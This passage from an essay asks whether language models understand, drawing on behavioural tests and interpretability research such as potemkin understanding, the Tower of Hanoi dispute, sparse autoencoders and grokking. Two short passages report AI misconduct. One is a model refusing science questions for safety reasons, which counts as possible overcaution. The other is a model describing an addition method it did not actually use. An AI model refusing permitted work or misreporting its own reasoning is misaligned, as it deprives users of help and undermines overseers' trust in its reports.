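The theorem concerns only how closely a machine's behaviour resembles ours, so the argument also needs a premise about understanding to bear on sapience. Block's Martians, for example, could understand physics and still imitate humans poorly.

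### Idealised learners and actual ones

Proofs of this kind usually concern the worst case as problems grow without limit, but engineers have to solve particular problems of a particular size. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points. Their methods exploited the structure of that problem, and no theorem guarantees that the same methods will work on every other problem of that size.

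An impossibility proof applies to an actual machine only if the machine meets the proof's conditions, and sometimes one does. Suppose a hospital gives a language model its records of a new drug. Sicker patients were more likely to get the drug, the records don't show how sick they were, and nobody has run a trial or knows how the drug works. The records may then be equally consistent with the drug helping patients and with it harming them. A model a thousand times larger would be no better able to tell which is true, and neither would the best statistician. We could reasonably expect either of them to notice this and ask for a trial.

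## What behavioural tests show about understanding

We can find out whether a particular language model would ask for the trial by giving it the hospital's records. Researchers have tested models on thousands of tasks. People who say that machines do or don't understand are usually thinking of results from tests like these.

In 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, 480 language-processing researchers answered a survey question on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense"; 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) reported this result in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and warned that tests designed for people might not work on machines. That warning still applies, although the models of that time are obsolete.

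### Why a high score can mislead

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. That person tensed up as Hans tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, which was his cue to stop. Melanie Mitchell discusses the horse as a cautionary tale for AI in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

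A good score should change our minds only if a system without understanding would probably have done worse. Suppose we think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model understands some subject, and that a model with understanding would pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time. Let *q* be the chance that a model without understanding would pass. After a pass, the probability that the model understands is

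(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *q*)

If *q* is 10 per cent, a pass raises the probability from 30 to 79 per cent. If *q* is 50 per cent, a pass raises it only to 44 per cent, and if *q* is 90 per cent, the probability stays at 30 per cent.

Questions that a model has seen in training raise *q*. Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with stories, such as one in which a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and somebody moves it while he is out. A child who understands says that the boy will look in the cupboard. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did as well as people on such stories and better than people at recognising irony. But many of the study's questions came from published work, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training.

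Shortcuts also raise *q*, even when nothing has leaked. In one test, a model read an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then had to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fits the argument. BERT, the early Transformer, did nearly as well as people on such questions. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, whatever the argument was about. When they rebalanced the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

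### New and altered questions

Researchers can avoid leaked questions by writing new ones. Keller and Eisenmann report that on one new set of questions about beliefs, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. On another set of forty stories, it did about as well as six-year-olds. So leaked questions could not explain all of its success.

A familiar question is often more revealing when it is altered, because someone who has memorised the answer will give it even when it is no longer correct. In a standard story, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed the altered one, answering that she believed the bag held chocolate.

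It is less clear what GPT-3.5 was missing. Another group found that many of these errors disappeared when they told the model that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. In those cases the model had apparently failed to infer this for itself, but could work out what the person believed once it was told. Finding the cause of an error therefore takes further changes to the question, beyond the one that exposed it.

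Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, collect many results of this kind. They report that GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, solved many of the standard stories about beliefs, but small changes to the stories could easily make them fail. Those models are out of date, so the survey is better evidence about how to test a model than about what current models can do.

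### Explaining a concept and using it

A third design checks whether a model can use the concepts it explains. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked, it said that its own words didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) name this sort of failure after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

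Their argument starts from how exams work. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haiku wrong in a predictable way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise:

- An *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*.
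- A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that no human misunderstanding survives. Any interpretation a person might have that agrees with *f*\* on the keystone agrees with it everywhere.
- A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone but disagrees somewhere else.

An exam made of keystone questions is therefore a valid test of understanding for people, but it is valid for models only if they misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

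To measure how often this assumption fails, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the time both at producing an example and at editing one. They also misclassified about 28 per cent of the cases when they had to say whether something was an example. The published rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that 1 would correspond to guessing.

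In another experiment, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged what it had produced. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, again undoes the doubling. On the corrected figures, GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, which writes out its working before it answers, about 2 per cent. But in a third experiment, where models answered questions they had written themselves and then graded the answers, o3-mini's grading was wrong by its own standard about a third of the time.

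This is good evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 often could not use concepts they could define, but weaker evidence that they failed in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no competent person would make, but they did not report giving the same tasks to a group of people. Many students can recite a definition but not apply it. The researchers anticipated this objection, and found that requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition improved the models' later answers only modestly.

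The definition is also very strict, because a single disagreement with *f*\* counts as potemkin understanding. Even a poet who once misjudged a rhyme would fall short of full understanding. How often a model fails matters more than whether it ever does, and we can't infer from the 2025 rates how often the models of late 2026 fail.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The most widely reported failures of 2025 involved puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, although the method stays the same.

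In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to models that write out their working. The models did well with a few disks, got worse as disks were added, and failed almost completely from about eight. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also began to write less, although they had plenty of room left. Putting the method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

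Lawsen (2025) objected within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The best objection concerned River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple team had marked models wrong for not finding one. The team dropped those cases in a revised version of its paper and pointed out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a case that takes 11 moves to solve.

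Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space or cut the list of moves short because it was long, but this explains much less. Eight disks take 255 moves, or some 2,550 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and the models could use up to 64,000. They also typically made an illegal or wrong move after about 40 moves, rather than stopping early.

When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one. He admitted that he had run too few trials for a firm result. Such programs are common in textbooks, so a model could have remembered one.

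Neither side gave enough weight to how quickly small errors accumulate over many moves. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is that probability raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | Perfect solutions if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
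| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A sudden drop in a model's score on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle doesn't have to mean that it has suddenly lost the method. A model that got 99 of every 100 moves right would seem to collapse at around eight disks even if it worked the same way throughout. A constant error rate can't fully explain the results, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

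*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so that the model could not run out of output space, but it still started failing the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. Those versions are easy despite their size, because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time. The model had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such shortcut works.

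*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and tests models including GPT-5 Pro. It attributes sharp collapses in performance on the Tower of Hanoi to solutions that are too long for a model to keep track of. The difficulty may therefore persist in models newer than those Apple tested, though GPT-5 Pro is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

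### Tests of novelty

Some tests are designed so that neither memory nor practice helps. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests, started by the computer scientist François Chollet. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. When Chollet and colleagues presented the test in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, the best AI score was 3.0 per cent. By September 2026 the best score in a table published by OpenAI was 95.0 per cent. The rise is far too large to dismiss just because the table was OpenAI's own.

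ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best model scored 0.50 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. The foundation reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

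That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard figure is the fair one for comparing models, but the gap shows again that it matters whether we are asking about a model alone or a model together with its equipment.

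These results count strongly against the claim that such systems can only repeat what they have seen. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is dealing with new cases, which is much of what Hills asks for. But engineers can train a model on huge numbers of similar games, and a high score may then partly reflect that practice. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

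In mathematics, researchers can set a problem that nobody has solved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

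A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean-checked proofs could contain errors, and other mathematicians have had little time to examine them. So it is too early to say how many of the 722 are correct, new and interesting.

If even a few dozen of the proofs are new, recitation can't explain them. But search could have helped produce them. A system that tries thousands of approaches and keeps whatever Lean accepts might find a valid proof with less insight than a mathematician would need. We could learn more by asking the model which assumption is crucial, or what goes wrong without it, since a mathematician who understood her own proof could usually answer.

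### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, what she does with it on a particular occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased ate was grey" is grammatical English, but most people get lost in it. Chomsky's explanation is that they know the rules but run out of memory. Likewise, a person listing 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without looking at the pegs would probably make a mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that she misunderstood the puzzle.

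If we make this allowance for people, we should make it for machines too. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argued in 2024 that researchers often don't, and take a model's failure as a lack of competence when something incidental caused it. Andrew Lampinen found an example in research on sentences like the one about the mouse. People had seemed to handle these sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice beforehand. When Lampinen gave the models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had.

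Refusals are an even clearer case. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes an example. Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions for safety reasons. On a test of graduate-level science, it placed second with 93.18 per cent when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56 per cent and it dropped to 94th place. The lower score is almost no guide to how much science the model understands, because it may be able to answer the questions it refuses.

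Such an excuse needs its own evidence, since otherwise it could be applied to any failure. *LEAD*, a March 2026 study of long puzzles, uses a design that could supply some. It gives the model the best strategy from the start and compares two conditions. In the first, the model works through the whole puzzle in one go. In the second, it makes each move from a description of the current position alone. If a model reliably makes the right move in the second condition but not in the first, its trouble is in keeping track of the position.

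The distinction between performance and competence also applies to success, because a good performance may owe nothing to competence, as with Clever Hans. People also give good answers for bad reasons, and they fail altered questions too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, though they know it was Noah. Nobody concludes that they don't understand the story. We shouldn't conclude that about a model that makes the same mistake either, provided it can correctly answer who built the Ark.

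### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We could work out the physics of its circuits, study how its designers meant it to work, or assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will do what is sensible given those aims and beliefs. Dennett called the third approach the intentional stance, and it is usually the only practical way to play against the computer. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs, because having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way.

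The stance works well for language models across a very wide range of questions. If we suppose that a model knows Paris is in France, we can predict its answers to hundreds of questions, including some that nobody has asked before. The stance works less well in other cases. If we had supposed that GPT-4o knew what a rhyme was, we would have wrongly expected its lines to rhyme. On Dennett's view, the attribution of knowledge is therefore partly right, and there is no hidden fact that would settle the rest.

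Block's lookup table is an awkward case for this view because someone taking the intentional stance would predict its conversation very well. A follower of Dennett could exclude the table by adding a condition on what happens inside the machine, but that would concede Block's point.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Dennett's cautious remarks about chess computers. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT and similar systems have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of what such a system does, and not from a theory of mind or an account of its computations:

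1. ChatGPT answers questions, offers suggestions and corrects mistakes.
2. Such abilities come as a connected set. Something that answers questions well generally knows the answers, what knows something believes it, and what acts for a purpose has intentions.
3. So we have good reason to attribute the whole set.

They don't think that errors defeat the argument, because people also make things up and reason badly. They also ask why a thinker must have whatever a critic says a model lacks, such as a body. Often nobody has a good answer, for example when the question is why understanding prime numbers would require a body.

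Step 1 is the weak point. A sceptic will say that ChatGPT "answers" only as a calculator does, and nobody infers that a calculator has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a calculator does one thing, while a language model explains, objects, summarises and changes course when we correct it. This range of behaviour does make their description more natural for a language model than for a calculator.

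Step 2 is also less secure for machines than for people. In people these abilities almost always go together, but the potemkin results show that some models could define a concept and still fail to use it correctly. A system may also understand things without wanting or intending anything. Lin counts both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs have no understanding at all" as mistakes, and recommends describing what a system can reliably do without treating fluency as a sign of beliefs or desires. One can accept Cappelen and Dever's case that LLMs understand some subjects, for which the evidence is quite good, and reject their case that LLMs have desires.

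Models may also understand in a way that people don't. Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether we should still call correlations spurious if enough of them together did everything that human understanding does. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and proposes studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, who can't tell us what they are thinking either.

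### Moving the goalposts

Many people who work on AI complain that sceptics keep changing what counts as intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. According to this complaint, sceptics said that machines couldn't play good chess, then that they couldn't hold a conversation, then that they couldn't solve unfamiliar puzzles, and after each success they said the task had never required intelligence.

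Dropping a test after a machine passes it is sometimes reasonable. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed that he was wrong, and it was right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. There was also good reason to stop trusting the questions about felons once Niven and Kao had found the shortcut. In both cases, people had learned how a machine could pass without the ability they were looking for. Someone who drops a test only because a machine has passed it, without knowing how, lacks that evidence. It would help if sceptics said beforehand which results would change their minds.

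Some sceptics have never changed their position. Searle granted in 1980 that his room would answer as well as any Chinese speaker, but denied that it understood Chinese. He didn't treat success as the criterion for understanding, so no test score could refute his view. The position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can't also cite failures at the Tower of Hanoi as a reason to think that models don't understand.

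A more moderate sceptic might say that good performance is necessary for understanding but doesn't prove it. Failures would then count heavily and successes only a little. In the earlier calculation, when *q* was 50 per cent, a pass raised the probability of understanding from 30 to 44 per cent, while a failure would have lowered it to 8 per cent. But successes must still count for something, because if failing a test makes understanding less likely, passing it must make understanding more likely. A long run of passes on tests with different weaknesses could be considerable evidence of understanding. If the sceptic thinks that all of those tests share a weakness, she needs to say what it is, and one way to find it is to look at what happens inside the model when it answers.

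## What the inner workings of language models show about understanding

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while it answers a question, change any of them and rerun the calculation, which nobody can do with a human brain. They can therefore do more than the visitor to Leibniz's mill, who could only look at the parts. Working out what the numbers mean is difficult, and the field that tries to do this is called mechanistic interpretability.

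### Reading a network's activity

At each layer, a network represents each token by a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Most researchers assume that the network represents a recognisable property by a direction in the space of possible vectors. They call this direction a feature. A vector that extends far in the "furry" direction represents something furry. A single number in the vector rarely corresponds to a recognisable property.

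A network needs far more features than it has numbers in a layer, so it can't keep all their directions at right angles to one another. But a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. If two features are 85 degrees apart, a strength of 1 along the first registers as only cos 85° ≈ 0.09 along the second. The network can tolerate this much interference, especially between features that seldom occur together.

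One tool for reading features is a probe, a small separate program that looks for a property the researcher has chosen. To build a probe for whether a text is about politics, she collects vectors **x** from texts that are and texts that aren't. She then fits a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score

**w** · **x** + *b*

is positive for the political texts and negative for the others. The weights give the direction of the feature.

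Probes can find patterns that aren't there. If a layer has 5,000 numbers, a probe can almost always separate 5,001 examples perfectly, even if a researcher labelled them by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore have to test a probe on texts that they didn't use to fit it.

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told which ones to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024 and has since replaced several times. They approximated each vector from the model's middle layer as a sum of features,

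**x̂** = **b** + *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is a direction and each *a* is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. Training chooses the directions and strengths to make

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

as small as possible on average. The first term is the error of the approximation. The second is a charge for using features, at a price λ, and it forces the autoencoder to describe each token with only a few of them. In the largest run there were about 34 million features to choose from, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The approximation accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, so as much as a third may have gone unexplained.

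### Why researchers have to intervene

Finding a property in a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it. A mechanic can tell how fast an engine is turning from its noise, but muffling the noise won't slow the engine. Jin and Harrasse put this warning as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real" in their June 2026 talk, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*. The same problem arose with the two coins, where an observer could learn which one controlled the other only by setting one herself.

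*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the model's internal activity. Shifting the activity slightly in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word at some point. The directions along which the activity is strongest give a short list of words the model is ready to produce, including many it never produces.

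Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and set it several tasks. The word "Spanish" was prominent in the lens every time. They then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model read the question. The model now said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted into the text. They got similar results with eight passages.

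The model used the same representation to name the language and to reason about it, but must have relied on something else to write in it. Anyone who only read the activity would have concluded that the model used that representation for all of these tasks.

Interventions can also mislead. If researchers push a feature far beyond its normal range, they may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself and learn little about how it usually works. Swapping two directions at ordinary strength is therefore usually better evidence than a very large push.

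### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz sort the findings into three tiers. In conceptual understanding, a model connects the many ways the same thing can appear. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. In principled understanding, it finds the rule behind many facts.

Their main example of the first tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The first of their three requirements for such a feature is sensitivity, which means that it should respond to the bridge however the bridge appears. Anthropic reported that the feature responded to mentions in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages, and also to photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

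A feature for bridges in general would also pass that test, so the second requirement is specificity. Templeton and colleagues took roughly a thousand cases in which the feature was active and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the feature's description fitted each text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest responses were essentially all to the Golden Gate Bridge, and some weaker ones were to similar bridges and other monuments.

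The third test was to steer the model by turning the feature up. Before the change, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it had none. With the feature at ten times its normal maximum, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its beautiful orange colour. So the feature affects what the model says, though this was a very large increase.

The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name because most of the time that the feature is active, it is only weakly active and the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This would matter if later layers responded to the weak activity, because the feature would then have effects that its name doesn't describe. The steering experiment doesn't show whether they do, since it only turned the feature up.

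The method is also open to doubt. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that just under half of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also produced seemingly interpretable features from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A plausible label is therefore not enough evidence for a feature, though the Golden Gate Bridge feature has more evidence than most.

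This evidence supports the fairly modest claim that the model uses a single inner state to represent very different words and pictures of the same thing, and that this state affects its answers. People's concepts do this too, but it doesn't require full understanding, since a child can recognise the bridge in every photograph without knowing what bridges are for.

### States of the world: a board nobody showed the network

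Knowing something about the Golden Gate Bridge means connecting it to other things, such as San Francisco or 1937. Beckmann and Queloz describe how one layer can do this. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the layer's weights produce a vector with a large component in the "in San Francisco" direction, and the network adds this vector to its existing representation. A connection like this is fixed once training ends, but a model following a story or a game would have to keep track of facts that change.

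In the classic study of how a network does so, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained no boards or rules, only strings like "E3, D3, C5". The network learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

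Li compared the network to a crow that sits outside a window while two friends play a board game and call out their moves. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves too. The friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like the pieces on the current board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only on the rearranged board.

At first, researchers could read the network's record of the board only with complicated probes, which might have been computing the board themselves rather than finding it in the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues then noticed that, because the network moves for both sides in turn, what matters for the next move is whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" read all 64 squares almost perfectly. When researchers changed the network's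 record of a square, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using the record.

Even in a game as small and orderly as Othello, the network was inconsistent. Towards the end of a game, it seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board and more on simple rules of thumb. Other researchers found that it had many narrow rules for particular squares and patterns, as well as neurons that responded to the stage of the game and made moves common at that stage more likely.

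The July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues looks for something similar in large models. They gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed the word "spider" in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping concepts produced the substituted concept's answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

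Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the animals changed the answer directly, which could happen if the "spider" direction contained a bit of "8". They compared this swap with a swap of the answers themselves. Swapping the animals worked only in earlier layers, so the model apparently identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

They also tested whether a model uses one concept in several ways. They replaced its internal state for "France" with the one for "China" during questions about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. This resembles what Kvanvig calls grasping the connections in a subject, because the model uses a single state in many different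 inferences. But the effect is inconsistent, whereas a person who mistook France for China would answer all three questions as if they were about China.

The directions in the lens make up only a small part of the model's activity. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using them, it could still converse normally but lost its ability to do more demanding reasoning. The researchers were studying their own company's models, and outsiders have not yet checked most of the results. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face write-up, does reproduce a small example on a model that anyone can inspect. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss a great deal.

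### Principles: addition on a circle

The clearest case of a network finding a rule comes from a very small network that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network saw only some of them in training.

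The model began by memorising. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its score on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking", from a science-fiction word for deep understanding. One of them had discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

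Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. It treats each number *a* as an angle *wa*, where *w* is 360 degrees divided by 113, or a whole-number multiple of that. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The network has only the sines and cosines of the separate angles, so it combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

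sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For 55 + 71, with one full turn for the whole clock, the angles are 175.2 and 226.2 degrees. The first formula gives

(−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) ≈ 0.75

and the second gives about 0.66. These are the cosine and sine of 41.4 degrees, which is the angle for 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because angles that differ by a full turn have the same sine and cosine.

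To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. But a cosine is nearly flat at its peak, so 14 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 13. To separate them, the network does the calculation at five frequencies and adds up the scores. At a higher frequency, each step on the clock turns the angle further, so 14 scores further below 13. The table shows this with two frequencies, 1 and 20.

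| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

With frequency 1 alone, 13 scores less than 0.002 higher than the next-best answer. Using both frequencies increases the gap to 0.13, and the next-best answers are then 19 and 7.

The researchers confirmed this account by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. They removed everything except the trigonometric circuit to measure how well it worked by itself, and removed the circuit to measure how much the network had memorised. The circuit had been growing gradually long before the score on unseen sums jumped. Training also penalised large weights, which favoured removing the thousands of memorised sums once the circuit could do the same job. The jump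 came as the network lost them.

So one network went from being like LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, to being like EQUATION, while its score on the training sums stayed at 100 per cent. This is good evidence that training on examples can produce a rule. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding. This seems too generous on Hills's account, because the network can solve new sums but can't explain one or use what it has learned for anything else.

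### Parallel shortcuts in a large model

Large language models do more than one kind of sum, and their methods are less tidy. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The model worked through the steps in order without writing them down.

Within a single step, however, a model may add numbers by a method that isn't taught at school. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path produced a rough estimate of about 92. Other paths worked on the final digits, and one of them produced a final digit of 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together these results were enough to determine the answer. If the estimate narrows it to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

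When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Presumably it had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add because correct sums lowered its penalty.

The mismatch between the model's explanation and its method weakens one kind of evidence for understanding. We usually take a pupil's explanation as a sign that she sees why her method works. The model explained a method it hadn't used, so we can't use that explanation to judge whether anything in the model connects the steps it took with the reasons they work. The mismatch doesn't show that the model can't add. Combining an estimate with an exact last digit is a legitimate way to find a sum, and it works for any pair of numbers if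 the estimate is good enough.

### Orbits without Newton

A network can also make excellent predictions without finding the principle a physicist would look for. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a Transformer trained on simulated solar systems. It accurately predicted where a planet would go next from its path so far, including in systems it had not seen.

Isaac Newton explained such paths with a single law. The force between two bodies is

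*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where the *m*s are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To find out whether the network had anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If it had already organised its knowledge around forces, it should have learned this easily from a few examples. It did badly. The researchers then used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. From the network's predicted forces it recovered nonsensical formulas instead of Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

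The result is striking because the network had very nearly all the information it needed. Anyone who knows three successive positions of a planet can estimate its acceleration as

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

and the force is the acceleration multiplied by the planet's mass. A network that predicts the next position has therefore all but determined the acceleration. But it had not represented this in a way that it could use for a new task.

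The network may have learned something about the shapes of orbits without learning about the forces behind them. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton published his law, and we wouldn't say that Kepler understood nothing about them. But Newton's law also covers tides, falling apples and the paths of comets, and somebody who knows only the shapes of orbits can't extend that knowledge to those. The experiment is good evidence that the network lacked this wider understanding. It is weaker evidence about models also trained on physics textbooks, since this one was trained only on orbits.

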